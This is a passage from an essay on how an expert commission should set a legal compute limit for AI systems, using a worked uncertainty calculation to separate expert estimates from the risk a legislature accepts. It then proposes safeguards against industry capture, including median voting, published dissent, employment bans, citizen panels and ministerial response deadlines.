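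### Can experts supply only the facts?

Even a commission free of capture needs a reason why others should obey it. The philosopher David Estlund asks experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than a patient what an operation will do, but still needs the patient's consent to operate. The usual answer is to let experts settle the facts and elected politicians decide how much risk to accept.

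Nutt's work shows how easily scientific judgments mix with value judgments. In 2007 he and his colleagues scored 20 drugs on nine kinds of harm and averaged the scores. Pharmacologists are well placed to judge how addictive a drug is. But averaging treats addiction as being as important as, say, the cost to the health service, and a voter could disagree with that without making a scientific mistake.

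In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because accepting a claim means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept anything, because they can report a probability and let others act on it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim.

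A compute limit makes a good test of their disagreement. Suppose the commission's best estimate is that a system covered by clause 1 of the invented statute needs 10²⁷ FLOP. It treats the power of ten as normally distributed, with a standard deviation s that expresses its uncertainty. If the legislature accepts a 1% chance that such a system fits under the limit, the limit should be

10^(27 − 2.33 × s) FLOP.

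For a 10% chance, 1.28 replaces 2.33.

| Chance the legislature accepts | Limit if s = 1 | Limit if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1% | 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

With s at 1, a legislature that chooses 1% instead of 10% lowers the limit 11-fold. But at 1%, experts who choose 1.5 instead of 1 for s lower it about 15-fold. No experiment can show which value is right, because nobody has built such a system. Experts will tend to choose the larger value if they fear missing a danger more than they fear a needless ban, and the smaller value if the reverse is true. So Rudner seems to be right about this number.

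Separating the two questions is still worthwhile, because it lets people see choices that are hard to see in a single figure. Suppose a minister prefers a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. If s is 1, choosing that limit means accepting about a 16% chance that a forbidden system fits under it. The minister could still choose it but would have to defend that risk in public, and the experts would have to defend their value of s in the same way.

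### Which safeguards would help

The commission should therefore publish the limit along with its best estimate, its uncertainty, the level of risk it applied and each member's own estimate. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel smoothed its disagreements into a broad consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point". A legislature that reads only the consensus can't tell how many members disagreed.

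Taking the median of separate estimates also makes a small captured group less powerful. Suppose three of eleven commissioners think a forbidden system needs 10²⁵ FLOP, five say 10²⁶ and three say 10²⁷. Averaging the exponents gives 10²⁶, and so does the median, or middle estimate. If companies persuade two of the three lowest to say 10³⁰, the average rises to about 8 × 10²⁶, but the median stays at 10²⁶. Campaigners who won over two of the three highest could not lower the median either. The method fails once one side controls six seats, so mixed membership matters, and no single minister should appoint everyone.

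Limiting where commissioners can work after they leave would make it harder for companies to influence them with the promise of a job. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger ethics rules, and most of the people they interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. But Wei and colleagues also warn that governments need to recruit technical talent. A two-year ban on working for AI companies might deter good candidates unless the commission kept paying them during that time.

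A panel of citizens chosen by lottery could advise on how much risk to accept. Ireland convened 99 citizens to consider abortion, among other subjects, before the 2018 referendum that ended its constitutional ban. Such a panel has a better claim than engineers to speak for the public about risk, though whoever chooses its expert witnesses can influence the result, and its members would have to judge small probabilities, which are hard to picture. A panel would suit a review of the accepted risk every few years, but not each revision of the compute limit.

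Courts cannot decide whether s should be 1 or 1.5, but they can check whether the commission followed its own published method. If only injured parties can sue, the threat of litigation will push the commission towards higher limits. A company that loses a billion-dollar project will readily challenge a strict limit, whereas a lax one may injure nobody in particular until it is too late to prevent the harm. Letting independent researchers and campaign groups sue as well would reduce this bias, but it would also lead to more cases.

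If a minister has the final say, the law should require the minister to answer the commission's advice in writing within, say, 30 days, and should keep the stricter of the old and proposed figures in force until then. Under the British principles of 2010, ministers should give reasons, but there is no such default. A minister could still reject good advice, as happened with nitrous oxide, but could not let it lapse by ignoring it. Commissioners would also need fixed terms and protection from dismissal except for misconduct or incapacity, so that a chair could not be dismissed for criticising the minister's figure in a public lecture.
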